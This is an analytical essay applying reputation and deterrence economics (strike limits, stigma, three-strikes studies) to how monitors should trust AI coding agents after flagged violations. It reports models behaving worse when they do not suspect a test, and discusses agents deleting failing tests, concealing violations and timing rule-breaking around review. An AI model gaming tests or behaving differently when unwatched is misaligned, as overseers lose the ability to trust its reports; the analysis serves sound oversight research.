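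Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. This may mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic also offers the innocent explanation that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, which it could also do in real use.

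Telling a model that someone is watching can also make it suspect a test. *Training Natural Schemers* studied a model at several stages of training and found that every trained version was more likely to judge that it was being tested when the prompt said a monitor was watching. If a model complies more after such a notice, it may be reacting to the apparent test rather than to the prospect of being caught.

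The number of clean reviews a monitor needs depends heavily on how often the agent recognises that it is being reviewed. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, puts the recognition rate at about 29% of transcripts in the main test suite, based on the model's internal activity. Suppose the unreliable type of coding agent recognised 29% of its reviews and always complied in those. The monitor would then need 17 clean reviews after Monday's flag, instead of 12, before accepting its work unread. That increase is manageable, but if the agent recognised nine reviews in ten, the monitor would need about 160. The 29% comes from artificial scenarios, and the rate for reviews of ordinary work could be quite different.

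OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret an improved record. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have misbehaved half as often, but the flags would also halve if it misbehaved as often as Sol and reviewers caught 40% of its violations compared with 80% of Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

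OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra was better at staying within its permissions, which makes a real improvement more likely. But the company warns that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise the tests. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

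### Fixed dispositions

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that deterrence works on AI systems. A flag does not change a model's weights, so unlike an eBay seller who has lost customers, the coding agent does not carry the experience into its next task. On this view, punishing an agent has no effect until its developer retrains it, and the monitor should treat its disposition as fixed.

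The objection is right that, between updates, a flag can influence the agent only through something the agent reads, such as a notice that someone will review its work or a copy of its own record. But an agent's violation rate can change while its weights stay fixed. The agents in *When Agents Lie* had the same weights from the first round to the last, and some changed their behaviour considerably. A model can have a fixed tendency to behave better when its prompt mentions a reviewer. The monitor therefore needs to know what the agent's behaviour depends on.

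| What the violation rate depends on | What a clean review is evidence about | Effect of telling the agent about a strike limit |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | Similar tasks, whether or not anyone reviews them | None |
| Signs that someone is watching | Tasks with similar signs | Fewer violations if the agent takes it as such a sign |
| The agent's record and its expected future use | Tasks on which the agent has as much to lose | Fewer violations, especially close to the limit |

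If the first row is right, the two-type calculation applies unchanged. A strike limit can still remove unreliable agents, but it cannot make any agent more careful. If the second row is right, a standing notice of review may prevent more violations than any penalty. The theory of reputation applies in full only if the third row is right. In that case, the agent may imitate a reliable one for as long as its record is worth protecting.

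A monitor can test for the case in the second row by putting a notice of review in a random half of 400 tasks and reviewing all 400. Suppose the agent violates its rules on 1% of tasks with the notice and 10% of tasks without it. With the error rates used earlier, reviewers would raise about 3 flags on the tasks with the notice and 17 on the rest. An agent that ignored the notice and violated its rules on 5.5% of all tasks would receive about 10 flags in each half. Both agents would receive about 20 flags in total, so an observer with only an ordinary record could not distinguish them.

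To test for the third row, the monitor could show the agent its own record and a strike limit, and vary the number of flags at random. *The Confidence Game* comes closest to this test. Its model responded to the stakes and to the user's beliefs, though not under every version of the prompt. The evidence for the second row is better, since it includes tests by developers on their own current models. None of these studies shows that a deployed agent protects its record when its instructions give it no reason to. Until a monitor has tested its own agent, it is safer not to assume that flags will deter violations or that good behaviour under review will continue without review.

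## When a past violation raises trust

A strategic agent that is one flag away from exclusion has more reason to comply than one with a clean record, so a flag can raise trust. Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014) show in *Variable temptations and black mark reputations* how this effect arises and what limits it. Their model assumes that the agent values being used in the future, and studies have not yet shown that deployed AI systems do.

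### The black-mark model

In the model, a system performs a series of tasks. Before each one, the system learns its temptation, *x*, which is what it would gain by breaking a rule on that task. Temptation varies at random from task to task, and the monitor never sees it. The coding agent might gain little by deleting a failing test when the bug is easy to fix, and a lot when the bug is hard.

If the monitor doesn't use the system, both get 0. If the system complies, both get 1. If the system violates a rule, it gets 1 + *x* and the monitor loses 1. After each task, the system continues to the next with probability *s* and otherwise leaves permanently.

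A violation adds a flag, or black mark, to the system's record with probability *d*, and a compliant task adds a false flag with probability *f*. The monitor sees only the total number of flags. All systems are alike, so a flag carries no information about a system's type and can matter only through incentives.

In equilibrium, the monitor applies a strike limit. Let *v*(*b*) be the value to the system of its current and future tasks when it has *b* flags. At the limit, this value is 0. Below it, a system that complies gets 1 now and keeps *v*(*b*) unless a false flag moves it to *v*(*b* + 1). A system that commits a violation gets an extra *x* but moves to *v*(*b* + 1) whenever the reviewer catches it. The violation is therefore worthwhile only if *x* exceeds a threshold:

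*t*(*b*) = *s*(*d* − *f*)(*v*(*b*) − *v*(*b* + 1))

This is the expected loss of future value from a violation. The value of having *b* flags is then:

*v*(*b*) = 1 + *s*[(1 − *f*)*v*(*b*) + *f* *v*(*b* + 1)] + *e*(*b*)

Here *e*(*b*) is the average amount by which temptation exceeds the threshold, where tasks with temptation below the threshold count as 0. The value at the limit is known, so anyone can solve these equations backwards from there, one flag at a time.

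Aperjis and colleagues prove that the threshold rises with each flag, and by a growing amount. A flag matters less to a system with a clean record, because the system will still get work and may leave before it reaches the limit. A system one flag from the limit loses all its future work if the reviewer catches it, so it breaks a rule only when the temptation is very large.

### A worked example

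Suppose *s* is 0.9, so an agent can expect 10 tasks in all. Suppose also that temptation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 and that every flag is correct. The average excess over a threshold *t* is then (10 − *t*)²/20.

With a strike limit of 2, an agent with one flag would lose everything at the next flag, so its threshold *t*(1) is 0.9 × *v*(1). Its value *v*(1) satisfies 0.1 × *v*(1) = 1 + (10 − *t*(1))²/20, which gives *v*(1) = 10.28 and *t*(1) = 9.25. For an agent with a clean record, the threshold *t*(0) is 0.9 × (*v*(0) − 10.28), and the same kind of equation gives *v*(0) = 17.18 and *t*(0) = 6.21.

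| Flags | Value to the agent | Threshold | Chance of compliance | Monitor's gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.18 | 6.21 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10.28 | 9.25 | 93% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | – | Not used | 0 |

The first flag therefore raises trust from 62% to 93%, although the agent is the same as before.

A limit of 3 would not work because the monitor would refuse every new agent. The monitor needs at least 50% compliance to break even, and an agent with a clean record would have a threshold of only 4.96 and comply 49.6% of the time. Agents with one flag would comply 62% of the time, and those with two flags 93%.

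The monitor sometimes does better with a limit below the highest one that works. If tasks that an agent misses after exclusion count as 0, the monitor gains an average of 0.51 per task with a limit of 1 and 0.45 with a limit of 2. The agent prefers the limit of 2, which is worth 17.18 to it at the start, compared with 10.28 for a limit of 1. Aperjis and colleagues show that agents always prefer the highest workable limit, while the monitor's preference varies. In one of their examples, the monitor does best with a limit of 1 and agents with a limit of 4. When temptations are several times larger, both prefer a limit of 3, because under a stricter limit the monitor would meet too many agents it had already excluded.

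### Patience, errors and stakes

The limit rises as agents expect to be around for longer, since they then lose more if they are excluded. It generally falls when reviewers miss more violations.

| Change to the example | Highest workable limit | Compliance with no flags | Compliance one flag below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 62% | 93% |
| Agent expects 5 tasks instead of 10 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
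| Agent expects 20 tasks | 4 | 55% | 100% |
| Agent expects 50 tasks | 10 | 52% | 100% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of violations | 2 | 57% | 83% |
| Reviewers catch 50% of violations | 1 | 68% | 68% |
| Reviewers catch 20% of violations | None | – | – |
| 5% of compliant tasks get false flags | 2 | 58% | 76% |

False flags usually lower the limit, but Aperjis and colleagues give an example in which a false-flag rate of 1% raises it from 10 to 11, because an agent that may lose some of its allowance to false flags has to be more careful with the rest. No limit works at a rate of 23%.

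The row for a 20% catch rate shows what can happen if a monitor sees the 93% compliance rate and decides to review less. Suppose it now reviews only a quarter of the flagged agent's work and catches 80% of the violations there, so it flags one violation in five. Once the agent knows this, its compliance falls from 93% to 45%. The flag raised trust on the assumption that review would continue, so the monitor can't use it to justify reviewing less.

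High stakes leave even less room for the effect. The monitor breaks even at 50% compliance when a violation hurts it as much as a good task helps it. With the earlier payoffs, an uncaught violation leaves the monitor 95 worse off and a good task only 5 better off, so if it had no chance of undoing the harm, it would need 95% compliance to use an agent. In the worked example, even a limit of 1 gives only 93%. If the agent expected 20 tasks, a limit of 1 would work, but a limit of 2 would not, because compliance with a clean record would be 72%. The agent would have to expect about 760 tasks before the monitor could allow it a second chance. Under a limit of 1, the monitor never uses a flagged agent, so it has no occasion to trust an agent more after a violation is recorded.

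In this model, the monitor can't allow an agent more flags just because it has completed thousands of tasks. When Aperjis and colleagues let the monitor see the number of tasks as well as the number of flags, the highest workable limit stayed the same. A long history would be good evidence about an agent's type if agents differed, but here they are all alike. An agent with more flags to spare than the limit allows would violate too often, however many tasks it had completed.

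### Why random forgiveness does not help

A monitor might hope to keep agents in work longer by ignoring some flags at random or occasionally erasing a record. This helps the agents, but it weakens the incentive that made flagged agents behave well.

To see the loss in the worked example, suppose the monitor uses a limit of 1 but ignores about 60% of violations at random. This policy is worth 17.18 to a new agent, the same as a limit of 2. But the agent now complies 62% of the time on every task and never reaches the stage where it would comply 93% of the time. The monitor's average gain falls from 0.45 to 0.10 per task.

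Aperjis and colleagues found the same pattern in every example they tried, including ones in which the monitor resets the whole record with some probability. When 10% of compliant tasks produced false flags, random resets were better for both sides than a limit of 1, but a higher limit without resets was better still. They conjecture, but have not proved, that simple counting always compares this well with random forgiveness.

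A flag raises trust only if the agent would lose more from the next one, so fixed periods of exclusion do not raise trust. In the worked example, the monitor could exclude an agent for three tasks after each flag and then take it back. The agent would comply 52% of the time, enough for the monitor to keep using it. However, its compliance would be the same before and after each exclusion, because it would lose the same amount from every flag.

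### When flagged systems are worse

Real AI systems differ in reliability, and those with recorded violations are more likely to be the unreliable ones. This selection effect works against the incentive effect. For example, the Chinese auction site EachNet gave sellers a warning when it upheld a complaint and removed them after three. The black-mark model predicts that a given seller would behave better after each warning. But Aperjis and colleagues point out that sellers with two warnings could still be worse than sellers with none, since sellers may differ in self-control or in the temptations they face.

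eBay sellers appear to have behaved worse after their first bad rating. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found that later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. Selection alone does not easily explain this, because a seller with a fixed rate of bad sales would wait as long, on average, for the second complaint as for the first, so something about the sellers or their situation probably changed.

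One likely explanation is that the first complaint hurt sales the most. Cabral and Hortacsu found that an eBay seller's weekly sales growth went from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating, and that later ones had much less impact. Sellers therefore had a strong reason to protect a perfect record, and less reason to take care once they had lost it. A strike limit would have the opposite effect on incentives, because each flag matters more as the limit approaches. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and they received more complaints just before they did. They may have taken less care because they no longer had future sales to protect, though a failing business could also cause both the complaints and the exit.

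California's three-strikes law greatly increased sentences for repeat offenders, so it has the rising penalties that the black-mark model requires. Whether someone qualified depended partly on the order of their offences. A person who committed a "triggering" offence and then another felony faced a different potential sentence from someone who committed the same two offences in reverse order. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, compared such people before and after the law took effect. Since they had committed the same crimes, differences in criminal disposition should largely cancel out.

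Iyengar estimates that the law reduced participation in crime by 20% among people eligible for a second strike and by 28% among those eligible for a third. The larger drop nearer the limit fits the model. This doesn't mean that people with two strikes offend less than people with none, because the comparison deliberately removes the differences in disposition that matter for that question.

The crimes that people still committed became more serious. Among those eligible for a third strike, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points. Iyengar attributes this to the law, under which a minor felony could now bring much the same sentence as a serious one. Some offenders also moved to neighbouring states with milder laws. An agent near its strike limit could similarly save its violations for tasks with a lot to gain or commit them where nobody keeps a record. In the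 worked example, an agent with one flag gives in only to temptations above 9.25. If the most tempting violations are also the most harmful, the monitor will see fewer but worse violations. Counting a serious violation as more than one flag would restore some of the difference in punishment.

Researchers disagree about the size of the deterrent effect. Several earlier studies that Iyengar cites found little change in overall crime, though others found deterrence. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) reviewed about three dozen studies of prison and crime and reanalysed the eight whose data and code he could obtain or reconstruct. He found significant methodological problems in seven and had to reinterpret four. In *Incapacitation* (2017), he reads the research as showing that stiffer sentencing hardly deters crime in the United States today. The 20% and 28% estimates are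 therefore best taken as a case in which deterrence may have worked, not as typical figures.

### Which effect is larger

A monitor can compare the effects of selection and incentives by estimating how much each multiplies the expected violation rate. Selection multiplies it by more than 1, because a flagged agent is more likely to be of a bad type. Incentives multiply it by less than 1 if the next flag would hurt the agent more than the last one did. Trust rises if the product of the two factors is below 1, because the monitor then expects fewer violations than it did before the flag.

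In the two-type example, one flag raised the expected violation rate about tenfold, from 1.1% to 11%. For trust to rise, the prospect of a second flag would have to cut the agent's violations by more than 90%. A 28% cut, as in Iyengar's larger estimate, would lower the rate only from 11% to 7.9%, so the flag would still reduce trust a great deal.

The result is different when agents are similar. Suppose half of them violate on 1% of tasks and half on 2%, with the same reviewers as before. A flag then raises the expected violation rate from 1.5% to 1.62%, a factor of 1.08. Any incentive that cut violations by more than about 7% would bring the rate below 1.5%, and a cut of 28% would bring it down to 1.16%.

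A long record also reduces the selection effect, because the monitor already knows most of what a flag could reveal. If earlier reviews had left only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent was the unreliable type, one flag would raise the expected violation rate from 0.50% to 0.58%. A 28% cut would then be more than enough for trust to rise. Simulations by Hui, Klein and Stahl (2022) suggest that an eBay seller's ratings reveal its type after about 100 transactions. A complaint is therefore mostly evidence of type when the seller is new, and matters more for incentives once the seller is established.

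The incentive effect is likely to be larger when agents are well known, similar to one another, and close to a strike limit they know the monitor will enforce. The selection effect is likely to be larger when agents are new and of uncertain quality, or when later flags have milder consequences for the agent than the first. If the agent ignores its record entirely, only the selection effect remains.

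A monitor could measure the incentive effect separately with a test modeled on the three-strikes comparison. It could take agents with the same number of flags, set the exclusion limit just above that number for some and higher for others, and tell each agent its limit. The two groups would be equally good on average, so any difference in their violation rates would come from how close they were to exclusion.

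### Verified repair

A violation can also raise trust by revealing a fault that someone then fixes. Trust can rise this way even if the system has no interest in its future, because the repair changes the conditions that caused the violation.

Suppose the coding agent deleted the test because of an ambiguous instruction. The monitor rewrites the instruction, reruns Monday's task 10 times, and sees no deletions. If the agent deleted the test in 30% of runs under the old wording and the new wording made no difference, this result would occur only 2.8% of the time. The rewrite therefore probably worked and made the agent safer than it was before anyone noticed the problem.

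Even so, the monitor's trust may end up lower than it was on Sunday, since finding one fault can be evidence of others. Suppose 90% of agent set-ups (the model with its instructions and tools) contain one fault and 10% contain ten, and each fault causes a violation on 0.5% of tasks. The expected violation rate is 0.95%. A violation is ten times as likely in a set-up with ten faults, so after seeing one, the monitor should put the chance of ten faults at 53%. Perfectly repairing the fault that caused it leaves either none or nine. The expected rate is then 2.4%, more than double the rate before the violation.

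In this example, the repair raises trust only if fewer than about 1.4% of set-ups contain ten faults. Repair is therefore more reassuring when the monitor has good reason to think the set-up was sound. A monitor can also look for related faults while fixing the first, for example by searching the instructions for other vague permissions. Retraining the model is harder to verify as a repair because it may leave part of the old disposition in place.

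### Voluntary admission

Suppose the agent had deleted the test and then reported that it had done so. The monitor would learn that the agent had broken a rule, but also that it was willing to disclose a violation.

In the two-type example, suppose reliable agents admit 90% of their violations and unreliable agents admit 10%. An unreliable agent then commits and admits a violation on 3% of tasks, and a reliable one on 0.45%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the agent being unreliable is therefore 6.7, compared with 60 for a confirmed violation whose discovery didn't depend on the agent's honesty.

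| What the monitor learns | Chance that the agent is unreliable | Chance of a violation on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 1.1% |
| A violation that the agent admitted | 12% | 4.0% |
| A confirmed violation, with no chance to admit it | 55% | 16.7% |

The admission greatly reduces the loss of trust but does not reverse it. For trust to end up higher than before the violation, unreliable agents would have to admit fewer than 1.5% of their violations, so that almost all admissions came from reliable ones. When the monitor already knows about the violation and is waiting to see whether the agent will mention it, an admission has a stronger effect, lowering the odds that the agent is unreliable by a factor of nine.

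A system's reports of its own mistakes can be evidence of reliability even if the system isn't reporting strategically. Training may have given it the habit of reporting, and that habit is informative if reliable systems have it more often than unreliable ones.

If the system is strategic, the value of an admission depends on how the monitor responds to it. Under the inspection game's payoffs, concealing a violation is worth 0 to the agent on average when the monitor reviews a quarter of the work, so any penalty for admitting it would make concealment more attractive. If the monitor reviewed everything, concealment would be worth −3, and the agent would admit a violation whenever the penalty for doing so was less than 3. A monitor that wants honest reports from a strategic agent therefore has to review often and penalise admitted violations less than those it discovers itself.

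If admitting a violation raised an agent's standing above its level before the violation, a strategic agent could commit trivial violations just to admit them.

### When a spotless record is a poor sign

A clean record normally counts in a system's favour. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki describe a case in which wanting a clean record makes an honest party's work worse. A mechanic can tell whether each car needs a tune-up or a new engine, and the two are equally likely. Good mechanics want to do the right repair, while bad ones replace every engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not which ones the cars needed.

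Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2, and 20% of mechanics are bad. Honest good mechanics replace the engine on half of visits, and bad ones replace it every time. A visit to an honest good mechanic is worth 1 and a visit to a bad one is worth −0.5 on average, so a customer should visit as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad is below two thirds. Each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Three in a row raise the chance from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, at which point customers have no reason to come.

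Suppose customers think a good mechanic is 50% likely to be bad, and the next car needs a new engine. Replacing the engine would drive customers away, while a tune-up would prove the mechanic is good, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups. If future business matters enough, the good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. Customers can work this out, and they stay away at 50% because either type of mechanic would do the wrong repair half the time. Business therefore now ends at 50%, and the same reasoning then applies at 33% and finally at 20%. No customer ever comes, although four in five mechanics would have been honest if nobody had kept a record.

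The coding agent could face the same difficulty if its monitor allowed it to delete obsolete tests but flagged every deletion without checking whether the test was obsolete. An agent trying to look reliable would leave obsolete tests in place. Suppose one task in ten involves a test the agent ought to delete. An agent that did its job properly would have a 0.5% chance of completing 50 tasks without a deletion. An agent that completes 50 tasks with no deletions is therefore probably avoiding them, and an agent with four or five is more likely to be doing its job properly.

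This requires a strategic system, since an agent that ignores its record would have no reason to avoid deletions that look bad. It also requires a monitor that cannot tell justified deletions from unjustified ones, so a second review of each flagged deletion would let the agent make justified deletions without damaging its record. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss when customers, like the mechanic, have a long-term interest in the relationship. A monitor that expects to use the same agent for months can accept a few suspicious deletions early on to find out whether the agent is good.

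## When violators are excluded for good

Exclusion can be permanent for three reasons. The monitor may be right that the system is too risky to use. Or the monitor may be wrong but never find out, because an excluded system does no work and so produces no new evidence. Finally, the exclusion may cause the conduct that seems to justify it, since a system that can never regain trust has no reason to comply. Each of these can produce an *exclusion equilibrium*, in which the monitor never again trusts a system with a certain record and has no reason to change its mind.

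### Justified exclusion

In the two-type example, two flags raise the expected violation rate to 28%. At that rate, the monitor loses an average of 1.6 per task under reviewed use, so it should not give the agent the next task. If the agent's disposition is fixed and no new evidence arrives, the same calculation applies to every later task.

Exclusion of this kind can make everyone's decisions better informed. In Rasmusen's wage example, 20% of workers are criminals, and the courts convict half of the criminals. Each criminal adds 10 to an employer's output, and each other worker adds 20. If employers could not see convictions, they would pay everyone the average of 18, but when they can, they pay convicts 10 and everyone else 18.89. Each convict loses 8, which goes to the unconvicted workers, whose wages had been held down because employers could not tell them from the convicts. Rasmusen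 argues that this improves efficiency even if it deters no crime, because wages move closer to what people produce. Similarly, a flag that reveals a real difference between agents helps the monitor send work to the better ones.

However, the rule of excluding an agent above 20% accounts only for the next task, not for what the monitor might learn from it and use later.

### The evidence trap

About 6% of agents with two flags are reliable ones that were unlucky. If the monitor excludes every agent with two flags, it will never learn which were reliable or whether an unreliable one has since improved. The user in *The Confidence Game* had the same problem once she distrusted the agent enough to do every task herself.

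The monitor could give the agent with two flags more work as a trial. Suppose it reviews every task and excludes the agent for good at the next flag. If the agent is unreliable, the monitor loses 2 per task and the agent lasts about four tasks, so the total loss is about 8. If the agent is reliable, the monitor gains 3.9 per task and the agent will probably last for dozens of tasks. The odds are 15 to 1 that the agent is unreliable, so the trial is worthwhile only if enough work remains for the gains from the rare reliable agent to outweigh the losses from the unreliable ones.

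| Tasks left | Expected gain from the trial |
|---|---|
| 10 | −4.9 |
| 20 | −3.2 |
| 38 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 15.0 |

A monitor with 200 tasks left should therefore run the trial, although it expects to lose on the first task. After a third flag, the chance that the agent is reliable is only about 1 in 400, so a trial on these terms loses money however much work remains. The same is true after two flags if a substitute can do each task at a net value of 3, since a reliable agent would then be worth only 0.9 more per task than the substitute. Permanent exclusion is efficient in these cases, even though it will sometimes exclude a reliable agent.

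Several monitoring teams can be stuck in the trap together. If ten teams each have 10 tasks left, none of them gains by running the trial alone. The trial may be worthwhile across their 100 tasks combined, but a team that ran it and shared the result would bear most of the early losses. A developer or an industry body could solve this by paying for the trial.

AI systems can also be retested with less risk than employers can usually arrange when retesting a worker. The monitor can rerun old tasks in an isolated copy of its files, where a deleted test does no harm. Eight clean runs would lower the expected violation rate of the agent with two flags from 28% to 19%, enough to justify using it again with review. The reruns are informative only if the agent behaves as it would in real work, which is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being tested.

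A seller with a bad reputation may be able to recover without anyone's help. In *Reputation and Survival*, Bar-Isaac (2003) studied a monopolist whose customers slowly learn how good her product is. If she is still learning this herself, a long enough run of bad luck can make her stop selling. If she knows her product is good, she never stops, but a seller who knows hers is bad sometimes does once her reputation is low. Staying in business is therefore evidence of quality. For example, if customers put the chance of a good product at 10%, and half of bad sellers would quit at that point, the customers' estimate should rise to 18% for a seller who stays.

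The coding agent can't do this, because the monitor decides whether it gets to work. The agent's developer might be able to, for example by offering to pay for any damage during a trial. That offer would be expensive for a developer who knew the agent was unreliable, so making it would be some evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Why records of failure make the trap worse

How long an unlucky start lasts depends on the kind of evidence in the record. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs in which employers learn mainly from successes with jobs in which they learn mainly from failures. In the paper's basic model, an employer has one task at a time, and she can give it to either of two workers or use a safe alternative of known value. She learns only about the worker she employs. Worker A starts with a slightly higher chance of being good than worker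 B.

In jobs such as sales or entertainment, good workers occasionally have a great success and bad workers never do. The employer starts with A. As time passes without a success, her opinion of A falls until it matches her opinion of B, and from then on she treats them equally. If she initially thinks A is 52% likely to be good and B 50%, this takes only 8% of the average time that a good worker needs to produce a success. A's advantage is small, and it approaches zero as the initial gap does.

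In jobs such as flying airliners or guarding prisons, only bad workers have damaging failures, and they have them only occasionally. The employer again starts with A, but now each day without a failure improves her opinion of A. She therefore keeps A until a failure reveals that A is bad, and B gets no work before then. With the same starting beliefs, B can expect less than half as much work as A over a career. Bardhi and colleagues show that this gap remains even when the workers start out almost identical and the employer learns very quickly. Letting wages adjust doesn't remove it, because when there are too few tasks for everyone, employers still start by hiring the workers they expect to perform best.

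A record of violations tracks failures, so monitors should expect the second pattern. Suppose two agents each have about a 98% chance of being reliable, but the second's chance is very slightly lower because it has had one fewer clean review. Under the assumptions of Bardhi and colleagues, the second agent can expect at most about 2% as much work as the first. The monitor loses almost nothing, since the first agent is very likely to be reliable. The second agent's long absence from work is not a sign that something is wrong with it.

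When a job produces both kinds of evidence, the outcome depends on which arrives faster. A monitor could therefore weaken the effect by also recording successes that unreliable agents rarely achieve, such as finishing a task honestly when there was an easy way to cheat. Recording ordinary tasks done without violations wouldn't weaken it quickly, because unreliable agents often complete those too.

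### Self-fulfilling distrust

An agent can also be excluded for good when the monitor has nothing to learn about it. In the black-mark example from the previous section, all agents are alike, and strike limits of 1 and 2 are both equilibria. Under a limit of 2, an agent with one flag complies 93% of the time, because another flag would end its use. Under a limit of 1, the monitor never uses an agent with one flag. If the monitor used such an agent once by mistake, the agent would expect to be excluded afterwards whatever it did, so it would break the rule whenever it gained by doing so. The monitor is therefore right to exclude it.

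A system can be permanently excluded after a violation only if it cares about its future use and believes that compliance will not restore that use. The monitor must also prefer exclusion to using a system that violates at every opportunity. Whether deployed AI agents meet the first condition is still unknown.

Unlike in the evidence trap, a trial here works only if the agent believes that good conduct will bring more work. An agent that expects to be excluded after the trial will break the rules during it, and the monitor will wrongly conclude that the agent has a bad disposition.

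Exclusion may benefit the monitor even when it rests only on expectations. In the black-mark example, the monitor gains more per task with a limit of 1 than with a limit of 2, because agents with clean records are more careful. The monitor loses a useful worker when it excludes a flagged agent, but the threat of exclusion has to be real to influence other agents.

Rasmusen distinguishes self-fulfilling distrust from stigma based on information. In his own models, an employee's productivity doesn't depend on what the current employer thinks of him. When distrust is self-fulfilling, it does, and Rasmusen notes that the target is then arbitrary, since employers could equally well distrust people without criminal records, who would then become bad employees. A monitor can test its own rules for this effect by asking whether an agent flagged through a clerical error would behave worse if everyone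 kept treating it as a violator. If it would, the distrust is causing some of the bad conduct.

### How common marks weaken stigma

Stigma can have several equilibria even when it carries real information. In one of Rasmusen's models, committing crimes makes a worker less productive, and employers see only convictions. The wage penalty for a conviction is:

*y*(1 − *θ*)/(1 − *αθ*)

Here *y* is the productivity lost through crime, *θ* (theta) is the share of workers who commit crimes, and *α* (alpha) is the chance that a criminal is convicted. If *y* is 10 and *α* is 50%, a conviction costs a worker 9.5 when 10% of workers are criminals, but only 1.8 when 90% are. In the second case, most unconvicted workers are also criminals, so a clean record is worth little.

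Rasmusen shows that the same laws can therefore allow two stable equilibria, one where crime is rare because stigma is strong and one where crime is common because stigma is weak. There may be a third, unstable equilibrium between them. If crime rises slightly above that level, stigma weakens and crime keeps rising. Returning enforcement to its old level may then not bring crime back down, and Rasmusen suggests that a large temporary effort might work better.

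He also points out that stigma has little effect on repeat offenders. The first conviction does most of the damage to a person's reputation, and after several, another hardly matters. Deterrence therefore has to depend more on official penalties as a record grows.

Blume (2001), in *Stigma and Social Control*, models how people behave when offenders are marked but remain free. People get opportunities to commit crimes at random times. Anyone caught may pay a fine and is also "tagged", which brings social stigma until the tag wears off. The stigma is stronger when fewer people have tags. A second offence adds no further stigma, so tagged people commit every crime that is worth the risk of the fine. Untagged people also risk the stigma, so they commit only the more tempting crimes.

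The table uses the values from one of Blume's examples, with 60% of crimes leading to a tag, and varies how long tags last. Untagged people are assumed to take 10% of their opportunities throughout.

| Average length of a tag | Share of people with tags | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 8% | 17% |
| 100 periods | 47% | 53% |
| 1,000 periods | 90% | 91% |

Longer tags increase crime here because more people acquire one and stop worrying about stigma. The increase would be larger if untagged people reacted to tags becoming less harmful to those who have them. Very short tags also fail because they do too little harm to deter anyone. Blume proves that the long-run crime rate approaches its maximum at both extremes of tag length.

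The proof for very long tags requires that some crimes are tempting enough to commit even when stigma is at its strongest. Otherwise nobody would ever get a tag, and its length would not matter. In practice, false flags could have the same effect as such crimes, because they would slowly tag agents that had never broken a rule.

Blume's result also depends on tagged people still having opportunities to offend. A monitor that fully excludes a marked agent removes those opportunities, at least in its own work. The danger is greater if the monitor keeps using the agent but makes clear that the agent can never improve its standing. A strategic agent could then still commit violations and would have no reputation to lose by doing so.

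### A mark for betraying trust

In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, Li and Lukyanov (2025) describe a mark that ends all cooperation with its bearer. Each player lives for two periods, and meets an older player when young and a younger one when old. At each meeting, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1; if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets *b*, more than 1, and the other loses *ℓ*. This loss varies between players, and each knows only their own.

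A share *π* of players are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The rest are strategic. A player receives a mark only by defecting against an honest partner who cooperated, and only the player's next partner sees the mark.

A mark ends cooperation because it proves that a player is strategic. A marked player is also now old, with no future to protect, and so will defect. Both honest and strategic partners respond by defecting. Excluding the marked player is justified because that player would have defected anyway. Unmarked strategic players also defect when old, but their partners can't tell them apart from honest players.

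The only difficult choice is that of a young strategic player who meets an unmarked partner. Let *q* be the chance that an unmarked old player meets someone who cooperates. If the partner is honest, defecting gains the young player *b* − 1 now but brings a mark, which costs an expected *bq* later. If the partner is strategic, and so certain to defect, cooperating costs *ℓ* and achieves nothing, because defecting against a defector brings no mark. The player therefore cooperates only if *ℓ* is below a cutoff *ℓ*\*, at which the two sides balance:

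*π*(1 − *b* + *bq*) = (1 − *π*)*ℓ*\*

Since honest young players always cooperate with an unmarked partner, and strategic ones do so if their loss is below the cutoff, *q* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*F*(*ℓ*\*), where *F*(*ℓ*\*) is the share of strategic players below it. Substituting this gives the cutoff equation in the paper:

*π* − (1 − *π*)*ℓ*\* + *bπ*(1 − *π*)(*F*(*ℓ*\*) − 1) = 0

If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *F*(*ℓ*\*) is simply *ℓ*\*. As long as the cutoff lies between 0 and 1, the chance of cooperation is then:

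*q* = *π*(2 − *b*)/(1 − *bπ*)

With 30% honest players and a *b* of 1.2, the cutoff is 0.107 and young players cooperate with unmarked partners 37.5% of the time. The threat of a mark therefore adds only 7.5 percentage points to the 30% who would have cooperated without it.

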